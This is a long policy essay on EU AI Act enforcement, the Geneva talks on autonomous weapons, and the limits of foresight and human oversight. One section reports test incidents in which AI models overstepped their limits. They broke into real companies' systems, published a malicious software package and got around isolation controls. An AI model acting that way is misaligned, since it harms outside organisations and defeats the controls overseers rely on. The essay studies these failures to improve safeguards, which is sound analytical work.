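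Four months is a short time for such cases. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine of €120 million two years later. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) points out that the Commission has also used that law on generative AI. The investigation into Grok is an example. The two bans that the Grok affair prompted have applied only since 2 December 2026.

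Data protection cases show that fines can be hard to collect from companies outside the EU. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database by collecting billions of photographs from the internet, a practice that Article 5 now bans. Authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that EU data protection law applies to it, so regulators have had trouble making it pay. For a company with no assets in Europe to seize, the 7% limit on fines is no stronger a deterrent than the GDPR's 4% limit.

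National authorities are a more basic problem. Member states had to name them by 2 August 2025, but counts made in 2026 show slow progress:

| Date | Count |
| --- | --- |
| March 2026 | 8 of 27 member states on the Commission's list of contact points (Marcelin) |
| June 2026 | 9 had named both required types of authority, 12 had made partial progress and 6 had named neither (Future of Life Institute) |

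*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counts 72 regulatory bodies in 30 European countries as of 1 September, including 41 market surveillance authorities. These figures sound more encouraging, but they count bodies instead of countries, and Ireland alone has assigned market surveillance to 15 existing bodies. The paper also includes some authorities that the Commission's lists do not yet show, so those lists probably understate progress somewhat.

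Sources conflict on whether Denmark has named its enforcement authorities. The Future of Life Institute says that a Danish law named three market surveillance authorities from August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper article, said that Denmark had not named a national supervisor and lacked a route for complaints. The accounts might differ because a law can name an agency before it is ready to take complaints, but one of them may be wrong.

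Nobody seems to have published a full count of the staff these national authorities employ for AI work. At EU level, the unit that evaluates general-purpose models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The amended Act requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, subject to the EU's ordinary budget process, but sets no specific sum. The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to name an authority, but it has less leverage over a state that names one and gives it too few staff.

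### What an inspector can see

A banned purpose can be hard to detect in a lawful product. Suppose the vendor of the emotion-scoring tool renames it "conversation analytics", replaces its scores for anger and boredom with a score for "vocal energy", and removes any mention of emotions from the manual. According to the Act's recitals, detecting a raised voice counts as emotion recognition only if somebody uses it to infer an emotion.

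An inspector could have actors read the same script in calm, bored and angry voices and compare the scores. A large difference would show that the tool reacts to how people speak, but the vendor could answer that it only measures volume and speed. The training data would be better evidence. If people had labelled the recordings "angry" or "bored", the vendor's new name for the score would not be very convincing. The inspector should also look at what managers do with the score, because a message telling an employee that she "sounded fed up on Tuesday" would reveal more than the technical documentation.

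The Act's express right to source code covers high-risk systems, and a vendor hiding a banned use will not volunteer that its product is high-risk. The authority can still use its general powers under product-safety law, but it first needs a reason to examine a particular product. Employees are well placed to provide one, and a developer who remembers the old labels may help an inspector more than a month of testing would. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes new channels through which the public, companies that build on general-purpose models and whistleblowers can report suspected breaches to the AI Office.

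A training certificate doesn't prove that a recruiter could have overruled the tool, as Bauer points out. Inspectors can learn more about human oversight from the times in the log. A recruiter who confirmed 400 rejections in half an hour spent an average of 4.5 seconds on each. But if inspectors began to require at least a minute per file, a vendor could make the "confirm" button appear only after a minute.

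A test with planted errors would give better evidence, but an authority may have to organise it itself and may arrive too late. The AI Office can impose a fine up to five years after a breach ends, but companies generally need to keep the system's logs for only six months.

### Can penalties make up for weak inspection?

In theory, a large enough penalty deters companies even if inspectors rarely catch them. Bauer's model, published in September 2026, starts from a similar idea but concerns promises in contracts instead of fines from regulators. A client who buys AI-assisted work can't see whether a capable person stands behind it. The provider can make its claim credible by promising to pay if the work fails. If the client loses *v* and can prove the failure with probability *θ*, the promise must be at least:

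payment ≥ *v* / *θ*

For a loss of €100,000 and a 50% chance of proof, the provider has to promise €200,000. Proof becomes harder if the client checks the work with the same AI model that produced it, because the model may make the same mistake both times. If that lowers the chance of proof to 30%, the promise has to rise to about €333,000.

Courts in many countries refuse to enforce a clause that requires a payment far above the actual loss. Bauer argues that they might accept a higher payment if they considered human backup an interest worth protecting, but that clients pay for such backup only where promises of these payments are already enforceable. In some legal systems, the model therefore has two stable outcomes. Either courts enforce promises of large payments and real oversight is worth selling, or they don't and nobody can profitably prove that oversight exists.

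Bauer had a computer check the core of the mathematics, which establishes that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The assumptions are weaker, because Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human backup as an interest of this kind, and the numbers about courts and cases are calibrated, not estimated from observed behaviour. The model therefore gives no basis for predicting how companies will respond to fines under the AI Act.

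Suppose a company saves €60,000 a year by employing a nominal reviewer instead of a real one. If it cares only about money, the expected yearly fine must be higher than that saving to deter it. For a large firm that risks €60 million, a yearly chance of the maximum fine of just more than one in a thousand would be enough. A small firm with €10 million in turnover risks at most €300,000, so its chance would have to be more than one in five. Real fines will usually be lower than the maximum, though bad publicity and the cost of withdrawing a product also deter companies.

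No authority is likely to inspect a fifth of all small employers every year. Larger fines would in theory make up for fewer inspections, but they could bankrupt a small firm over an honest mistake, which is why the Act caps them. It would be more practical to make proof easier to obtain, for instance by requiring vendors to build planted-error tests into their tools and keep the results for inspectors.

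Private lawsuits will help with some kinds of harm. Bauer notes that member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026. It lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. In some cases, courts can also presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes proof too difficult. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so an applicant who lost the chance of a job because of a misread date would still have to rely on other law.

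## Autonomous weapons: the same design in international negotiations

The AI Act exempts military systems, so its detailed rules apply to a recruiter who supervises a CV-screening tool but not to an officer who supervises a drone that picks its own targets. The officer must still obey international humanitarian law (the law of war), most of which is older than such drones. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed special rules for autonomous weapons since 2014.

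The leading proposal has two tiers. States would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate all the others, partly by requiring human judgement and control suited to the situation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role as guardian of the law of war, recommends banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to apply force against people, and strictly limiting the rest.

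The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that already has protocols on particular weapons, including a ban on blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This meant the experts did not have to settle whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group adopted its final report in September 2026.

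### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The working definition in paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and other technology "operating together". Together they must be "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target, with loss of life as the result, without the operator intervening. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats target selection without human intervention as the core of the idea. A missile that steers itself towards a tank chosen by a soldier lacks this feature, because the soldier selected the target.

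The words "capable of" make the definition quite different from the AI Act's approach. Before the group adopted the paragraph, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that neither a system's primary function nor the purpose of its design matters, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A manufacturer therefore can't exempt a weapon from the rules by marketing it as an operator's aid. The American bill on superintelligence also relies on capabilities, but it would ban the capabilities it lists, while under this definition a capability only brings a weapon within the rules.

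"Operating together" may cover too much. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the older wording the station would not have been part of the weapon. The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, so the combination that counts as the weapon can change from one attack to the next. States might then have to review the legality of equipment not ordinarily considered a weapon.

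### The bans and the limits

Most of the prohibitions in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, apply existing law to autonomous weapons. Under the draft, states may not use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, or that otherwise can't comply with the law of war. They also may not direct one at civilians, or use one if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires.

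Under the December draft, states would limit the types of target, duration, geographical area and number of engagements (how many times the weapon may attack by itself) for weapons that remain legal. The draft set no figures, so it could allow an hour over one valley or a week over a province if the circumstances justified it. By the final session, the chair's proposals no longer included the number of engagements, and the ICRC was among those who asked for it to be restored.

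The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why with the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target during that journey, but unlike a tank, it could be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts contained such a restriction, but the July 2026 draft left it out.

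Negotiators made more cuts in the last days. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the cuts. The final report no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch does not list the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects among the cuts, and it still considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

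### "Control and human judgment"

For years the drafts required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The final report refers to "control and human judgment". "Human" now modifies only "judgment", so a state could argue that some of the control may be technical.

Delegations argued at length over this seemingly trivial change. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel welcomed it because the old phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement when they design the system, plan the mission and decide to activate the weapon. Britain also supported the new order, saying that armed forces use many kinds of control besides a person at a screen. Greece and Canada preferred the old phrase but said they could accept the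 new one.

States had a more practical disagreement about a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that incoming missiles may leave an air-defence crew only seconds, which is too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Bangladesh had the opposite worry, that allowing "indirect" control would reduce human involvement to something remote or procedural.

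The ICRC took a position between them. It said the law requires people to control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. An officer might control the effects beforehand by choosing a small area and a short time. This makes sense for air defence. It also gives the limits on area and duration a clear purpose, because they are the means of control when nobody can follow the attack as it happens. Control then depends heavily on whether the officer can predict what the weapon will do.

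### Unpredictability as the ground for a ban

Under the AI Act, a provider whose high-risk system behaves unpredictably has to test and improve it. For weapons, the ICRC (2026) instead proposes a ban. Its latest legal position paper would prohibit autonomous weapons "whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained".

The argument rests on duties that commanders already have, so it doesn't require proof that the weapon is especially harmful. Before an attack, a commander must judge whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This requires an estimate of what the weapon will do. If no reasonable estimate is possible, the commander can't make that judgement and so can't lawfully attack, even if the weapon would have hit only soldiers.

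Every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some extent. The ICRC (2019) traced the problem to the user's uncertainty about the specific target and about when and where the weapon would strike, and a weapon that selects its own targets always leaves some of that uncertainty. If any unpredictability were enough, the ban would cover every autonomous weapon and leave nothing to regulate. The ban's scope therefore depends on the word "sufficiently", for which the ICRC sets no numerical threshold.

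A workable standard for autonomous weapons might be modelled on artillery. A gunner doesn't know exactly where a shell will land, but knows from tests how widely shells scatter, and can refuse to fire if a school is within that distance. Singapore made a similar point about the law in general, saying that it requires a reasonable expectation, not perfect prediction. By this standard, an autonomous weapon would be predictable enough if its user knew how often it makes mistakes, and of what kind, in conditions like those of the attack.

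The conditions in which a weapon is used can affect the risk to civilians more than its software does. Suppose a drone searches for military trucks and mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a target. If 20 lorries drive through its search area in an hour, the chance of at least one mistake is about 2%. If the same drone searches for 24 hours over an area with ten times the traffic, it may encounter 4,800 lorries. The chance of a mistake then rises above 99%, unless the drone finds a real target first. A commander could reasonably accept the one-hour mission but should refuse the 24-hour one.

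Even a measured error rate may not hold in war. The enemy will paint trucks to look civilian or put out decoys, so a recognition system that worked in tests can fail in ways nobody has measured. This is a good reason to want some understanding of how the system recognises its targets as well as test scores. But if "explained" meant that engineers had to account for each output, the ban might cover most weapons that recognise targets with a neural network, including some that are more accurate than the soldiers they would replace.

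The late cuts therefore weaken the ban even if its wording survived. The ICRC had said that the July draft's ban on unforeseeable effects worked together with its requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Without those requirements, a state can more easily claim that it anticipated a weapon's effects. According to In den Bosch, the final text still requires that people can understand the anticipated effects in different circumstances, so the state would at least have to show some basis for its claim.

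### A gun, a drone and a list of targets

Warships have carried automatic missile-defence guns for decades. Common Dreams (2013) mentions the American Phalanx, which can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without a human command. It could also hit a crewed aircraft, so it is presumably "capable of" causing loss of life and falls within the definition. It would still be legal in most situations because it has a short range, its targets are military by nature, and the crew decides when to switch it on.

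That decision went wrong in 1996, when a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target after an officer gave the order to fire too early. Both airmen survived. The crew could hardly have stopped the gun once it started firing, so the useful safeguard was the officer's judgement about what else was in the sky. The same gun would need much tighter limits near a civilian airport.

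The United States (2020) described a missile that can recognise tanks. The American military calls it semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a particular tank and fires, but autonomous if the operator sends the same missile to circle over an area and find a tank to attack by itself.

The expert group's definition is hard to apply to this example. In den Bosch said that a "specific group of targets", such as a formation the attackers have identified themselves, is different from a category within which the system chooses. "Those six tanks" would be the attackers' own selection, while "any tank in the valley" would leave the selection to the drone. But he also said that the whole definition depends on capability, and the missile can choose for itself even when nobody asks it to. States could easily disagree about whether the definition covers firing it at one identified tank.

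Under the ICRC's proposals, a drone that attacks tanks within a small area and a short time could be legal. A drone that looks for armed men would be illegal, because the proposed ban covers any weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or has a target profile that represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. The proposals don't give the same protection to a tank's crew, who may also want to surrender.

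The last case is a system that recommends targets to an operator, who approves each strike. It seems to fall outside the definition because a person intervenes. Conn et al. (2025) warn in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that such decision-support systems may still significantly increase civilian deaths, and that lawyers focused on autonomous weapons may overlook them. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. The Israeli military replied that its analysts had to verify targets independently.

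South Korea's guideline on hiring has the same weakness, since adding a person who clicks "confirm" takes the tool out of the heavily regulated tier. In war, existing law partly addresses this by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and 20 seconds may well fall short of that. But if an operator can switch off the approval step, the system is "capable of" attacking without intervention, so on the chair's reading it should fall within the definition even while a person approves every strike.

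### Is existing law enough?

At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons with AI, that there was no convincing case for additional restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. Much of the expert group's text repeats existing rules. Türkiye put on record that it accepted the word "must" in the report only as a reference to obligations that states already have.

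The ICRC agrees that existing law constrains these weapons and already prohibits some of them, but thinks it leaves questions open. The dispute over "control and human judgment" supports this view, because states that accept the same law could not agree on whether a person must be able to interrupt an attack. An officer can't get a clear answer from the law while governments read it so differently.

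Russia's delegate also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. A machine doesn't panic or seek revenge, and a drone can wait for a vehicle to leave a crowded street when a frightened soldier might shoot at once. This is a serious argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but it doesn't count against most of the two-tier proposal, which would still allow precise weapons with well-understood effects. Greater precision also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths overall. Suppose an army kills ten civilians in 100 strikes. If a new weapon halves the number of deaths per strike but is so cheap that the army carries out 300 strikes, the total rises to 15.

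The argument has more force against the proposed ban on targeting people. If a future system recognised surrender more reliably than soldiers do, the ban would still prohibit it. The ICRC's best answer is that it expects such weapons, once developed, could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals, who may modify them or use them without the safeguards. That concern does not depend on how accurate the weapons are. Some earlier bans also came before a weapon was in wide use, and the ICRC cites an 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the protocol on blinding lasers.

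Supporters of a treaty also fear that nobody will answer for unlawful deaths. Christof Heyns warned in his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that an adequate system of legal accountability might be impossible to devise. The December draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". That is a sound principle, but prosecutors also need evidence. If no record shows why a drone attacked a bus, they will find it hard to establish that the commander should have expected the attack, and "traceability" was one of the words that negotiators deleted.

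A binding treaty would not automatically provide that evidence. States generally review the legality of their own weapons, much as the vendor of a CV-screening tool checks its own product. Türkiye also insisted that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data, and a foreign inspector would need both, or something close to them, to find out whether an army had disabled an approval step in software. The stronger argument for a treaty is that it would give officers and weapons designers a common minimum standard, which most would probably try to follow.

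### The November 2026 conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to Jurist. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law was sufficient.

European governments disagreed about the next step. Austria had said in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing. Britain had asked for a mandate with broad support and had not called for a binding treaty. Peru's role was mainly procedural, since the members had endorsed its ambassador as chair of the committee on autonomous weapons.

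The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Members will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward and pointed out that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate. The ICRC regretted the outcome, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate that delays a ban on weapons that target people. On 3 December the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again urged states to adopt that ban.

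In November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Human Rights Watch had reported 76 in favour of moving to negotiations in September. The November count includes states that were only "open", so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that 22 governments changed their minds. Under majority voting, the 70 treaty members among the 76 would already have been enough to start negotiations.

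Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it in another forum, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in the 1990s. The landmine treaty reduced the use of mines although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But it has proved fragile, since five European countries that border Russia decided to leave it in 2025. Russia has called it counterproductive to move the talks on autonomous weapons to another forum. Supporters must choose between a treaty that the main military powers would probably ignore at first and two more years of drafting in which any one of those powers can veto the result.

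## Decisions nobody anticipated: where foresight and supervision run out

The Red Cross wants to ban weapons whose effects their users can't adequately predict. The AI Act has no such general rule for civilian systems. A high-risk system that sometimes behaves unexpectedly may still be sold, as long as its provider has reduced the risks it could reasonably foresee and has made human oversight possible. Neither safeguard works well if the system does something that the provider never considered and the overseer doesn't notice or understand.

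### Four kinds of surprise

Sometimes the software works as designed, but a person finds a new use for it. Suppose the call-centre company has to cut 50 jobs, and a manager runs the CV-screening tool on existing staff to see who ranks lowest. The vendor tested the tool on applicants and never thought about redundancies.

A system can also go beyond its assigned task. For example, a company asks an AI agent to check an applicant's employment dates, and the agent emails his current employer, who didn't know he was looking for another job. Nobody had told the agent to do this or thought to forbid it.

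In other cases the system keeps to its task, but the overseer can't tell whether the output is right. For example, a system might diagnose a family doctor's patient with a disease the doctor has never seen.

A system may act too fast, or in too many places, for anyone to review its actions in time. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended share orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $400 million. The software was not AI. Staff could see that something was wrong but couldn't find the cause quickly enough. Errors can also spread slowly. If an update makes a screening tool misread foreign degrees, 100 employers may each reject a few good applicants a week without any of their recruiters seeing a pattern.

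### Does the law depend on foresight?

These cases suggest an argument against the whole layered design:

1. Bans and risk tiers attach to purposes that somebody described in advance.
2. Capable systems sometimes act outside those purposes.
3. Overseers can judge only what they understand.
4. The law is therefore weakest where surprise is greatest.

The claim about purposes is largely true of the AI Act, but it doesn't require providers to describe the future in detail. They must allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can also arise from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems". For example, a vendor of software that ranks people by their suitability for a job should expect some employers to use it on existing staff.

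A vendor can guard against a type of harm without predicting each instance of it. For example, the vendor of a recruitment agent can foresee that the agent may contact the wrong people, and can restrict whom it may write to, without imagining that it would email an applicant's employer.

How far this helps depends on how "reasonably" is interpreted. If it covered only mishaps that had already happened with similar products, providers wouldn't have to guard against a new kind of accident until it had happened once. If it covered every broad category of harm, almost anything would look foreseeable afterwards, and providers could never know how much testing was enough. A court would probably ask what a competent provider knew or should have known at the time. That standard becomes stricter as companies publish their incidents, because other providers can't easily claim that similar incidents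 surprised them.

The rule on substantial modification covers changes after sale that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, if they affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. If a product keeps learning in service, changes the provider described beforehand don't count. An unplanned change that does count requires a new assessment, but somebody has to notice it first, which is difficult when a tool's behavior changes slowly.

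The manager who ranks his own staff hasn't changed the software, so whether he has modified the system is debatable. Either way, he has breached Article 26 by ignoring the vendor's instructions. A harmful new use that appears on no list and that no instruction forbids is harder to address, because the Commission or the legislature would have to amend the lists.

### Models that broke into real systems

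In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems without permission. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products.

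In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used information from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when researchers showed them individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the earlier context. The researchers also reran parts of the incident with clearer signs, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real and decided that it was working on a copy of the entire internet.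 It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most of the reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

This supports the claim that capable systems act outside their purposes, although the models kept pursuing their assigned task and only went outside the area where they were supposed to pursue it. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and thinks such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out an attack. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

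The configuration mistake doesn't explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions there too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a similar incident in which the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

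Anthropic admits that its testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tested a model on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted area, but it has since added one. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Developers can therefore learn from unexpected incidents, but evidently not enough to rule out more of them.

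### Monitoring and incident reports

The AI Act deals with unforeseen behaviour mainly by requiring companies to look for it after the sale. A provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. A vendor with 100 customers may then discover the problem with foreign degrees that no single employer could see.

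Providers must also report serious incidents. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. An employer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

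The agent's email about the job applicant might qualify, because it may breach his right to data protection. One report would do little to remedy the harm to him, but it could lead the vendor to restrict the agent for every customer.

*Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, says the Commission has drafted guidance on what counts as a serious incident and how to judge whether the AI caused it. The page also confirms that the reporting duty for high-risk systems starts at the same time as the other duties for those systems.

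An incident can be reported only if somebody finds it. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test-run records missed one of the four break-ins, which happened in January and wasn't found until August. By then, a deployer that kept its logs only for the required six months could have deleted the evidence. These incidents also happened in tests before release, when the Act's monitoring rules for high-risk systems don't apply.

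### What overriding means when the AI is better

A study that Microsoft published in October 2026 is relevant to the claim that overseers can judge only what they understand. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the company's system asks about the patient, orders tests and revises its ideas as the results arrive. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A South Korean news report, 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), gives the figure as 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and internet searches and 22% for those without references. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

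The physicians were generalists, and 박 reports the objection that specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases. Still, a hospital that bought such a system might well assign an ordinary physician to oversee it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the cases were also simulated, so the study did not establish any effect on patients. A hospital study is planned.

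Suppose she replaces the AI's diagnosis with her own whenever they differ. The final diagnoses are then all hers, and on these cases 36 out of 100 would be right instead of 83. If she never overrides the system, 83 would be right, but her oversight would add nothing. Article 14 requires neither approach, because it lets her decide when to override. Reading it as a duty to prefer her own opinion would harm patients.

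She can use the power more sensibly by asking for evidence. One patient in the study kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. The Chinese outlet 字母榜 reports that an ordinary language model ordered several tests and reached no clear answer. Microsoft's system took into account that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, identified scurvy as a possible cause, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test. A doctor who would never have thought of scurvy can still order that test and read the result.

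The claim that overseers can judge only what they understand is therefore ambiguous. If "understand" means the doctor could have found the answer herself, the claim is false, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. If it means she has some way of checking the answer, the claim is true but applies to fewer cases. She can also judge things the system may have no data on, such as whether a nurse mixed up two samples or whether the patient would accept the treatment.

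The difficult cases are those where checking is dangerous or takes too long. If the only test is a brain biopsy, or the treatment has to start tonight, the doctor may have only the system's record with similar patients to rely on. She is then deciding whether to trust the system in general, and her approval is little evidence that this particular diagnosis is right. Gaube and colleagues distinguish spotting errors from handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. But in cases like these, the person taking over would often be less likely to solve the problem.

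### Stopping a system that follows the rules

A provider that discovers a fault must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system. Under Article 82, an authority can also order measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider can't block such an order by showing that it tested for every foreseeable risk.

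This weakens the conclusion that the law fails where surprise is greatest. Although the duties before sale depend on foresight, regulators can order a system stopped without having predicted the harm, provided they have time to act. An order that a vendor has 15 working days to obey may be quick enough for a tool that misreads degrees, but it would have come too late to stop Knight's 45 minutes of trading. The argument is strongest for unforeseen harm that is already irreversible when someone notices it.

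### Who answers for a surprise?

By the time an authority stops a system, someone may already have been harmed. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody responsible. He reasoned that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. A machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Blaming either would be unfair, and the machine can't bear responsibility itself. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

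One reply is that whoever chose to deploy the machine is to blame for taking the risk, just as a person who lets a half-trained dog loose in a playground is to blame even if they can't predict which child it will bite. This reply works well for Anthropic's incidents. People ran the tests with reduced safeguards, left the connection open and set no limits on the target, and those choices can be criticised whether or not anyone could predict the model's next step.

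It works less well for a hospital that tests a system thoroughly, restricts it, monitors it and still harms a patient. If deploying the system was reasonable, blaming the hospital seems unfair. But this may be an ordinary accident, and people already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. Matthias's problem becomes more worrying if such accidents are frequent, or if companies prefer systems that nobody understands because they make it harder to blame anyone.

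Under strict liability, the person who creates a risk pays for the damage even if they were careful and couldn't have foreseen it. Many legal systems apply this rule to owners of wild animals. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault. It also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they judge whether it is defective.

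But the same directive includes a defence that depends on what could have been foreseen. A manufacturer generally isn't liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time made it impossible to discover the defect, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. A provider whose model behaves in an unprecedented way has a better chance of using the defence than one whose model repeats a published incident.

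The directive also leaves out many victims. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property they use exclusively for work, so it wouldn't help the companies that Claude models broke into. The job applicant whose employer learned of his plans has suffered none of the kinds of damage the directive covers, but he could seek compensation under the GDPR for the misuse of his data.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it formally did so later that year. Victims therefore depend mostly on national law when the product rules don't apply. The proposal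 wouldn't have closed Matthias's responsibility gap, because a claimant would still have had to show that somebody was at fault.

Compensation also may not give victims everything they want. John Danaher, another philosopher, has written of a "retribution gap", in which people look for someone who deserves punishment and may find nobody. An insurer's payment would not close that gap, but it would cover a patient's care and give companies a reason to keep looking for faults they haven't yet imagined.

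### Safeguards that need less foresight

A company can restrict what a system is able to do instead of trying to predict every harmful action. If the recruitment agent can write only to applicants and colleagues, it can't email an applicant's employer, even if nobody foresaw that possibility. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

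Limits fail if someone configures them badly or the system gets around them. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports, the Hugging Face incident showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. Limits also make agents less useful in ordinary work, since an agent that can't contact outsiders can't check references.

Another approach is to make mistakes reversible. If the screening tool holds every rejection for a week, the vendor can correct a faulty update before any affected applicant receives a rejection, but every applicant waits a week longer. Delaying an action is also much safer than trying to undo it, because retracting an email doesn't erase what the employer has already read. Delays suit fast and widespread errors, but they don't help if the overseer still can't recognise the error after a week.

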